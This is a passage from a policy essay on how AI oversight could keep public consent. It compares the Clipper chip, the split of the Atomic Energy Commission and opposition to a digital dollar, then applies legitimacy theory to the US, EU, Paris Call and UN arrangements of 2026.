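Public opinion was less settled than the 1994 poll suggests. *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001) gives the wording of a Newsweek poll taken just after the September 11 attacks, in which 54% favoured reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, even if this might infringe on people's privacy, and 39% did not. The question did not mention key escrow and named terrorists as the target, so comparing the two polls can't show how far opinion had moved. They do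 suggest that many people who dislike government access in general will accept it when they fear an attack.

The government also looked for access in secret. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to put weaknesses into commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have spent more on such methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, avoiding a controller with public rules helped leave Americans with one they knew nothing about.

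Even with these qualifications, the Clipper chip is the clearest case of distrust helping an uncontrolled technology to win. Companies still had to obey the law, but the encryption that won was uncontrolled in the sense that no authority held a spare key to everyone's messages.

### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

Critics of the agency that controlled American nuclear power wanted more control over the industry. NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provided for both the development and the regulation of civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs, so an official who refused to license an unsafe reactor would hold back the industry that the agency was trying to build.

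According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the Atomic Energy Commission's rules were too weak on radiation limits, reactor safety, the choice of sites and environmental damage. Congress responded to the pressure in 1974 by abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. By then even supporters of nuclear power accepted that one agency should not both promote and regulate it.

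The law that divided the agency dates from October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). On January 19, 1975, the NRC took over regulation, and another new agency took over research and development. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the law also required any company director or responsible officer who learned of a serious safety defect to tell the NRC, and one who knowingly failed to do so faced a civil penalty.

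Distrust was probably not the only reason for the change. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) lists more efficient management as a purpose of the bill. The case is also better evidence about critics and legislators than about the public, since none of these accounts measures how many Americans distrusted the old agency. But it contradicts the idea that people will give up on regulation if they see a regulator as too close to an industry. The critics feared radiation, and reactors would have been more dangerous to them with no regulator than with a bad one.

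### Opposition to a digital dollar

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money that a central bank owes directly to its holder, unlike money in an ordinary account, which a commercial bank owes. Baker McKenzie's *The Digital Dollar Freeze* (2026) describes two main worries about a digital dollar. The government might program it to restrict what people could buy, and in a crisis people might move savings out of commercial banks so quickly that the banks could no longer lend normally.

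The best-known poll on the subject comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which surveyed 2,126 US adults with YouGov in February and March 2023, according to Kanapi (2023), in *Overwhelming Majority of Americans Oppose US CBDC*. Only 16% supported a digital dollar and 34% opposed it, but 49% had no opinion. Cato Institute's *Cato Survey Shows Few Americans Support Central Bank Digital Currencies* adds how many would oppose one under certain conditions:

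| If the government could | Would oppose a digital dollar |
|---|---|
| Control how people spend their money | 74% |
| Monitor people's spending | 68% |
| Freeze the accounts of political protesters | 59% |

Cato says opposition "skyrockets" when people learn about the risks, but these questions asked people to assume the harm would be possible. Someone who thought Congress would never allow control over spending could still say they would oppose a currency that came with it. So the 74% dislike such control, but perhaps only some of them expect it.

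Cato's poll also recorded whether people who trust a controller are the ones who support giving it power, which most AI polls leave out. Ledger Insights' *Most Americans still skeptical about CBDC, says Cato/YouGov survey* reports that support for central bank digital money correlated most strongly with trust in the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and with familiarity with the idea. BankBeat noted that 58% of people who called themselves very or extremely familiar with it were in favour. People who distrusted the likely controller thus tended to reject the new form of money, but Cato did not ask them whether they wanted money that nobody regulates.

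The United States had not issued a central bank digital currency when President Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 not to create one. A statutory ban followed on July 11, 2026, in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, directly or through an intermediary, until the end of 2030. Duke University's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026) reports that some House Republicans had threatened to block the act unless the ban became permanent and also stopped the Federal Reserve from studying the subject.

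The act passed the Senate by 85 votes to 5, according to The Defiant's *Congress Passes Fed CBDC Ban Through 2030, Sends Bill to Trump*, and the House by 358 to 32. These majorities are little evidence of what members thought about digital money. Most of the act is about making homes cheaper, so a member who had no objection to a digital dollar could easily have voted for it.

Most Americans kept their bank accounts and cards. Both involve a good deal of surveillance, because banks must report suspicious transactions and courts can order them to hand over records. Congress did not replace the digital dollar with unregulated money. Some opponents do prefer cryptocurrencies that no company or government runs, but nobody had to use one to avoid the digital dollar.

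### Comparing the three cases

Three features of these disputes may help to explain why they ended so differently:

| | Clipper chip | Nuclear power | Digital dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the harm that critics feared | The controller | The technology | The controller |
| Did ordinary users gain from an uncontrolled version? | Yes | No | Few did, because they already had bank accounts |
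| Was an independent controller available? | Not at first, though private key-holders were an option from 1996 | Yes, once Congress created one | Only partly, since many people distrusted the Federal Reserve |
| Result | Encryption without escrow | A separate regulator and stricter duties for companies | A temporary ban, with regulated banks left in place |

The three cases can suggest what to look for in disputes about AI, but they can't show which feature mattered most, because each differs from the others in several ways.

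### Fear of the controller and fear of the technology

Americans resisted control when they mainly feared those who would exercise it, and strengthened it when they mainly feared the technology. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, distrust of the government would probably turn people against rules that let officials watch individuals, such as one requiring chatbot companies to store every conversation for the police. The same distrust would probably do little to reduce support for safety tests of the most powerful models, and might increase support for an independent body to run the tests. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both kinds of rule.

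The comparison is imperfect because people fear both AI and those who control it, and one rule can affect both dangers. A licence for powerful models might keep them from terrorists but also give officials a way to silence critics. Encryption is a simpler case because it can hide a crime but can't help anyone design a virus. The 2001 poll suggests that a serious attack with AI could quickly make people more willing to accept control, even if they trusted the government no more than before.

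### What people gain, and what they already have

PGP was free and kept the government from reading people's messages, but few people used it in the 1990s because it was too difficult. Encryption became common when companies built it into products people already wanted. Open-weight models may likewise get little public support until many people depend on them, for example through a phone assistant that never sends their data to a company. This would help explain why so few people outside the industry defended open weights in 2026.

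Technology companies were also more united against key escrow than they are about open weights. An Apple lobbyist told Elmer-DeWitt in 1994 that industry was "unanimous". Anthropic and Nvidia now want different rules for powerful open models. If industry's opposition to key escrow was decisive in the 1990s, public distrust may achieve less for open weights than it did for encryption.

Encryption also meets Buterin's condition that defence should be easier than attack. A Clipper key was 80 bits long, so a computer trying a billion keys every second would need about 38 million years to try them all, while a cheap chip could encrypt a call instantly. People defending themselves against AI may not have this advantage. The benefits that ordinary users got from encryption are therefore weak evidence that they would be safer if everyone had the most powerful AI models.

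The alternatives people already have also matter. People who rejected the digital dollar could keep using regulated banks. Rejecting a powerful AI agency would, at present, leave them with AI that companies control, so someone who opposes the agency because they fear capture could give more power to companies they also distrust. If very capable open-weight models were already widespread, rejecting the agency would leave AI that nobody can restrict. The effect of distrust may therefore depend on when governments ask the public to accept a new controller.

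### The kind of independence available

The nuclear case suggests that distrust of an existing regulator need not lead people to reject control when Congress can create a separate one. The same may be true of AI, since independent experts and a new federal agency ranked first and second among the possible regulators Navigator Research listed. Support for uncontrolled AI would probably be higher if the only available controllers were companies and departments that answer directly to the president.

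But a more independent controller did not save key escrow, and the Federal Reserve's partial independence from the president did not reassure opponents of the digital dollar. Whoever ran them, both systems would have created a way to watch ordinary people. The NRC regulated the companies that built and ran reactors, so households that used nuclear electricity had little to fear from its powers. Independence may therefore reassure people more about an agency that inspects AI developers than about one that monitors AI users, although the three cases differ in too many other ways to establish this.

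An AI regulator could not always deal only with companies. Nuclear reactors are large, expensive and impossible to copy. The Senate committee's 1974 report included statistics from an Atomic Energy Commission survey of 27 nuclear power plants, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. A regulator could inspect the data centres of leading AI developers in much the same way. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the regulator would have to find copies on private computers, which would require some of the powers that made people distrust the Clipper chip.

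## What an oversight regime needs to keep public consent

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that an AI experiment on whole societies was under way "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). An oversight regime also needs consent, because voters who reject a regulator can elect politicians who promise to abolish it, and companies that reject its rules can look for ways to avoid them.

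### The right to rule and the belief in it

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane explain that an institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right.

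Legitimacy can mean public trust or the right to rule, and an institution can have one without the other. An AI agency that secretly took orders from a company would lose its right to rule but might keep the public's trust for years. An honest agency could lose that trust because of a false rumour. Polls measure only what people believe, so a government could improve its ratings by hiding its failures. An oversight regime should therefore give people good reasons to consent, as well as keep their consent.

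People's opinions also do not translate directly into actions, as Dreksler and colleagues warn. A programmer may obey an AI agency that they think has no right to exist, and an executive may praise the agency in public but quietly break its rules.

### Government by the people and for the people

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, divided democratic legitimacy into two parts in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy (government by the people) comes from decisions that reflect what citizens want, and output legitimacy (government for the people) comes from decisions that solve their problems. A central bank relies mainly on output legitimacy, since nobody elects its governor but people benefit from stable prices.

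Vivien Schmidt added a third part, throughput legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on how officials turn the public's demands into results, including whether they are competent, open and accountable and listen to the people affected. Schmidt argued that strong input can make up for weak output, and the reverse, but that good procedure can't make up for weakness in either. She also argued that bad procedure can discredit both. If inspectors took bribes to approve AI models, many people would stop trusting the inspections, even if an elected parliament had ordered them and no disaster had happened.

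Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard for global institutions, which can't hold worldwide elections. The consent of governments isn't enough for them, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states may have little choice. Their standard has five main parts:

1. Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
2. It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
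3. It provides benefits that people could not get without it.
4. Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
5. It gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge it and to challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

The third part matters most to people who favour uncontrolled AI. Someone who believes that widely shared open-weight models would make everybody safer will think an AI agency provides no benefit, however fairly its staff behave. Better procedures can win over people who fear capture, but they can't persuade someone who thinks control is unnecessary.

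### Why people comply

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), Margaret Levi studied how citizens of several democracies responded to military conscription, one of the heaviest demands a government can make. She described their consent as contingent, meaning that people are more willing to comply if they think the government is trustworthy and other citizens are doing their share.

One of Levi's cases is Canada, where the government had promised not to conscript men for service overseas and in 1942 held a national vote on releasing it from that promise. Nearly two-thirds of voters across the country agreed, but more than 70% in mostly French-speaking Quebec refused. Levi linked French speakers' resistance to the government's history of breaking promises to them. Quebec voters also had weaker ties to Britain, so distrust was probably not their only reason.

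Companies may behave in a similar way. Suppose ten AI developers have agreed to an expensive safety test. The first will do it regardless of the others, the second will if at least one other company does, the third if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which will only if all nine others do. All ten comply at first. If the first company then stops for an unrelated reason, the tenth sees only eight others complying and stops too. The ninth then sees only seven and stops, and so on until nobody does the test. But if fines forced the five most reluctant companies to comply, the other four would continue voluntarily, because enough others would still be complying.

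Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) dealt with ordinary laws, such as those on speeding and shoplifting. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Respondents' views of legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

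Tyler's survey can't prove that fair treatment causes compliance, because people reported their own offences and law-abiding people may already think better of the police. Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the test and invited drivers to speak. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. In a similar Scottish trial, drivers treated this way thought slightly worse of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had not yet established that fair treatment makes people obey the law.

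These findings are also difficult to apply to AI because drivers meet police officers in person, whereas most people will never meet an AI regulator. They will judge its fairness mainly from news reports and from what politicians they support say about it.

### How conditions could change a sceptic's mind

Together these accounts suggest six conditions for an oversight regime. These conditions can make control more acceptable by making capture less likely or less harmful. In the invented example used earlier, someone who saw a 30% chance of capture rejected control, while someone who saw a 10% chance accepted it. Independence and outside checks could lower a person's estimate from 30% to 10%.

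Some people will never believe that the chance is so low. But suppose that the law limited the controller's powers, so that capture cost society 40 instead of 100, while an honest controller still cost 5. The expected cost at a 30% chance of capture would be

40 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 15.5,

which is below the cost of 20 for having no controller. A person can therefore remain just as distrustful and still consent, provided that the weaker powers are enough to prevent the same harm from AI.

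### Independence from industry and from the government of the day

Republicans and Democrats swapped levels of confidence in the government on AI after the presidency changed parties, so a regulator that follows the president's wishes will have trouble keeping the consent of both. If it follows the industry's wishes instead, it will look captured to almost everybody. The Atomic Energy Commission lost its regulatory role partly because it was too close to the industry it promoted. Independent experts were the most popular choice in Navigator Research's poll, with 48%.

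The US executive order of June 2, 2026, on reviewing AI models before release, had a history likely to arouse such suspicions. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Their advice may have been good, but the public had no way to check, and Trump ended up asking less of the companies in the order he signed.

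An agency that is independent of the president is also less accountable to the people who elected the president. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the agency's goals themselves and leaving it to decide individual cases. In the United States, the Constitution also limits how independent an agency can be. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and the same would probably apply to the head of an AI agency led by one person.

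The public may also care less about formal independence than the 48% figure suggests. In the experiments on other regulators described earlier, performance and expertise affected trust more clearly than political independence did. Independence may matter mainly because it helps a regulator work competently and survive a change of government.

### Binding rules that also constrain the controllers

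In Levi's account, companies and citizens have different reasons to want binding rules. A developer is more willing to accept a costly test if its competitors can't skip it. Citizens are more willing to accept an agency's powers if the law also limits what its officials may do, for example by making it a crime to use a safety inspection to spy on a company's customers.

The public seems to prefer compulsory review. About a week after the June order set up a voluntary review, 68% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute they would support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports support from 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. The poll question did not cover whether the rules should also bind the government, but public support for Anthropic's limits on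 surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that many people would want that.

Rules written into law can become outdated quickly. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add one. A law can partly avoid this problem by fixing the duties and letting the regulator update the technical tests, but that gives the regulator more of the discretion that people who fear capture want to limit. Laws also can't fully bind a government that controls the legislature and ignores the courts.

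### Published reasons and outside checks

Outsiders can't tell whether an institution is captured, or whether it does any good, unless they can see what it decides and why. Buchanan and Keohane therefore rely heavily on outsiders such as researchers, journalists and campaign groups to test an institution's claims. A regulator that publishes its reasons makes favouritism easier to detect, because a rejected company can compare its case with an approved one.

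Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups in the United States asked the government to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. Large companies had already read it, but most open-source developers had not been shown it. A small developer who can't read the rules can't prepare for them, so secrecy can favour big companies even if no official intends it.

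Openness does not always increase trust. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen et al., 2013) reported experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which giving people more information had little effect on their trust and sometimes reduced it. An AI regulator that published every near miss might frighten people whom silence would have reassured. That is a reason to say less if the only aim is to raise trust in the regulator, but trust that depends on concealment may collapse when a journalist finds the records, and it gives nobody a good reason to consent.

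### A right to appeal

Anyone harmed by a decision should be able to ask someone who did not make it to review it. For example, a developer could challenge a refusal to approve a model, and a member of the public could contest an AI system's refusal of a loan or complain that the regulator has ignored a dangerous product.

Tyler's work suggests why appeals help keep the consent of people who lose. Someone who has explained their case to a neutral judge may accept a bad result that they would otherwise resent. The British conjoint experiment also found that people were more willing to accept AI in public services if it came with a way to appeal. Appeals protect against capture as well, because a faction that controls the regulator must also influence the body that reviews the regulator's decisions.

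Rich companies can delay rules by filing appeals they expect to lose. The delay matters especially for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. One solution is to keep a ban in force during the appeal and require a decision within a few weeks. An innocent developer would then lose some time, which does real harm when models become outdated within months.

### A real public say

Surveys give citizens only a small part in government. Dreksler and colleagues note that surveys have distinct limitations as a form of public participation. Respondents can't change the question, hear the other side or find out how their answers were used. Voters have more power, but they choose between candidates on many issues at once, and few base their vote on AI.

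Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules are more likely to be followed and to keep public trust when they match citizens' preferences. They base this claim on earlier research and did not test it in their experiment. Because they found that people preferred safety, they judge the American emphasis on innovation and company-led governance to be furthest from what people wanted.

Consulting the public can do more harm than not consulting it if nothing changes as a result. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lottery. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them by regulation. He then rejected some of them, and the government weakened others. In early 2021, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work. An AI regulator should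 therefore say in advance which decisions a citizens' panel can influence, and respond publicly to each recommendation.

### Visible results and a mandate that must be renewed

Guterres told the Security Council in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account", Xinhua reported. Passengers also trust planes because they know planes rarely crash. Accountability and safety records probably support each other.

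An AI regulator will find it harder to show that it works if its main task is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose that good oversight reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% a year. The chance of getting through five years without one then rises from about 90% to about 95%, so nobody will be able to tell from five quiet years alone whether the regulator halved the risk or did nothing.

The regulator should therefore report results that people can see sooner, such as how many models it tested, which serious flaws it found and how long developers took to fix them. It could also let independent researchers retest some of the models it has approved. However, a regulator that wants to look busy can count trivial faults as serious, and a single disaster could still destroy its reputation, even if it had prevented several others.

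A regulator whose powers expire has to justify them again to keep them. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, has had an expiry date since it was passed in 2008. Congress has renewed it each time, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadline gave critics bargaining power in 2024, when sceptics in the House blocked a vote on the bill and its supporters then shortened the renewal from five years to two to win some of them over.

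Each time the same deadline came around, AI companies could get rid of a regulator they disliked by persuading Congress to do nothing. Legislators could make only the most intrusive powers expire, such as access to private computers, and keep basic safety tests in force until Congress repealed them.

### What people ask for after hearing evidence

In a deliberative forum, a group of ordinary people learns about a subject, questions experts and discusses what to do. Their conclusions show what people may want once they have thought about it, which a quick poll can't show.

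Meta commissioned one of the largest such forums on AI. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in small online groups. They read briefing materials, questioned experts, and answered survey questions before and after the discussions. Most thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as companies told users. But Meta had asked how chatbots should behave, so the results don't show whether people wanted Meta to decide this.

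Belgium held a citizens' panel while it chaired meetings of the EU's national ministers. Sixty residents, chosen by lottery, spent three weekends between February and April 2024 discussing what the EU should do about AI. They had more time than the participants in Meta's forum, and a government would receive their results. However, the European Parliament approved the AI Act on March 13, while the panel was still meeting, so its members were too late to affect the law's main text. They could only hope to influence how officials applied the law or what came next.

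British participants have gone further and asked for new institutions. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people to consider technologies such as facial recognition. After hearing from police, companies, researchers and campaigners, the members asked for stronger laws, minimum standards, and an independent body with real authority to oversee the technology. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI for 11 members of the public in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit. The panel recommended a global body to govern AI and a national system that put citizens at the centre of decisions.

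Independence, binding rules, openness and a public say each came up in at least one forum. None of these groups is known to have called for a mandate that expires, possibly because the idea is less familiar. Participants who had learned about the dangers of facial recognition worried about the police and companies that use it, but they did not conclude that nobody should control the technology, which fits the rival hypothesis.

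These forums are still weak evidence about the whole public. People who agree to give up three weekends to discuss policy may trust institutions more than people who refuse. Organisers also choose the experts and the questions, and each forum was about how to govern AI or one of its uses. A participant who wanted powerful models to spread beyond anyone's control would have had to challenge the purpose of the event. In a better test, experts would present both Howard's case for open weights and the case for licensing, and participants would choose between them.

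Companies have also continued to run forums. In 2025 Stanford's lab announced one on AI agents that several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal, would join. Involving several firms makes it harder for any one of them to steer the discussion, but the companies still decide what to do with the answers.

### Where the conditions conflict

Experts and the public can disagree about what is safe enough. An elected legislature or a citizens' panel is well placed to decide how much risk society should accept in return for better medicines, but badly placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus more contagious. In principle, citizens can choose the acceptable level of risk and experts can measure whether a model exceeds it. But experts also make value judgements when they choose which dangers to test for, so they should publish those choices and let citizens challenge them.

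People may also have to choose between an AI system that explains its decisions and a more accurate one that doesn't. Two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in total, considered this choice in 2019. They generally put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The right balance therefore seems to depend on what is at stake, and a regulator that applied one rule everywhere would disappoint many people.

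Deciding how much to keep secret is more difficult. If a regulator published its tests for dangerous hacking skills, developers could train their models to pass them, and criminals could learn which skills to look for. But if it published nothing, it could approve its friends' models and reject everyone else's without the public knowing. Schools publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret until the exam. An AI regulator could similarly publish its legal powers, the kinds of danger it tests for and the consequences of failing, and let security-cleared inspectors from another branch of government examine the tests themselves.

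Independence can also conflict with a mandate that must be renewed. An agency that needs Congress's approval every two years has good reason to please the politicians and companies that could end it. A longer term, perhaps eight years, would protect the agency for at least one full presidency, but it would also keep a bad regulator in place for longer.

### Four arrangements at the end of 2026

The US order of June 2 asked developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it told the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to any model above a certain threshold.

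The administration had finished the framework by August 3, when an official told CBS News nothing about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The campaign group Protect Democracy had to sue for records. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

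Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, it combines the drawbacks of compulsory and voluntary review. Companies may feel unable to refuse review, but because officials never formally order anything, a company may have no decision to appeal. The public can't see whether officials treat every company alike.

The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is legally binding. The European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46, and elected governments also approved it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People can complain to a national authority, and they can demand an explanation of some important decisions that high-risk AI systems help to make. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national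 security purposes, so it does little to restrain governments in the areas where many people fear them most.

The EU's supervisors are also less independent than they may appear. National authorities must act independently, but the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, a political body that also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems. It had practical reasons, including missing technical standards, but people who suspect industry has too much influence could see the proposal as confirmation. Even so, the EU was the most trusted of the three powers in Pew Research Center's international survey.

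The Paris Call of November 9 is a set of promises by governments and companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead counts six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, possibly because more had joined. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by November 10.

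The declaration's signatories promised to follow strict safety standards under national authorities, publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns. But developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks strong enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. In Levi's terms, signatories have little assurance that others will comply, and they have even less because several leading developers did not sign.

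Guterres made his proposal at a summit in Barbados on November 23. He asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight, and support for countries that need help carrying these out (allAfrica, 2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to win governments' agreement.

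| Condition | US voluntary review | EU AI Act | Paris Call | UN proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: the agencies answer to the president | Partial: national authorities are independent, but the AI Office belongs to the Commission | Promised, with exceptions | Proposed |
| Binding rules that also constrain controllers | No | Yes for companies and many public bodies, but not for military or national security uses | No | Not yet |
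| Published reasons and outside checks | Largely absent: the framework was still secret in mid-October | Partial: the law is public, but much technical information is confidential | Promised for non-sensitive results | Proposed, without details |
| Right to appeal | None made public | Yes, through complaints and courts | No, though whistleblowers should get protection | Not among the listed elements |
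| Public say | Only through presidential elections | Through elected parliaments and governments | Only through the governments that signed | Only through member states |
| Visible results and a renewable mandate | No published results and no known expiry date | Regular reviews, but the act does not expire | No deadlines | No mandate yet |

Of the two arrangements already operating, the American one meets fewer of the conditions, and it covers the companies that build most of the strongest models. Americans who want oversight but see only a secret, voluntary review may reasonably doubt that anything better is coming. Some of them could support open weights as a hedge, although the surveys described earlier suggest that far more would ask for stricter rules.

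Guterres argued in Barbados that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. Buchanan and Keohane would not consider this enough, because many member states are not democracies. His argument does have some merit as a point about giving the public a say. By Guterres's count, 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI governance, while only a handful of governments back the Paris declaration. But Fathom found that Americans' support for international coordination fell sharply when it meant giving up control, so a UN body with binding powers could lose public consent in the United States, where it most needs it.

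Macron suggested giving the Paris Call more force by making acceptance of its principles a condition of market access. That could bind companies from countries that had not signed, because few would want to lose customers in Europe or Japan. It would also let a group of governments impose rules on people who had no vote in choosing them, and companies denied access would have good reason to demand an appeal.

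Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants small countries to be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency. She said that for her government this power "has to be a condition of the sale". National shutoff switches would spread control among many governments without a world regulator, and a faction that seized one could stop AI services only in that country. The switches would not stop open-weight models, and neither would the Paris Call, in which developers promised shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control".
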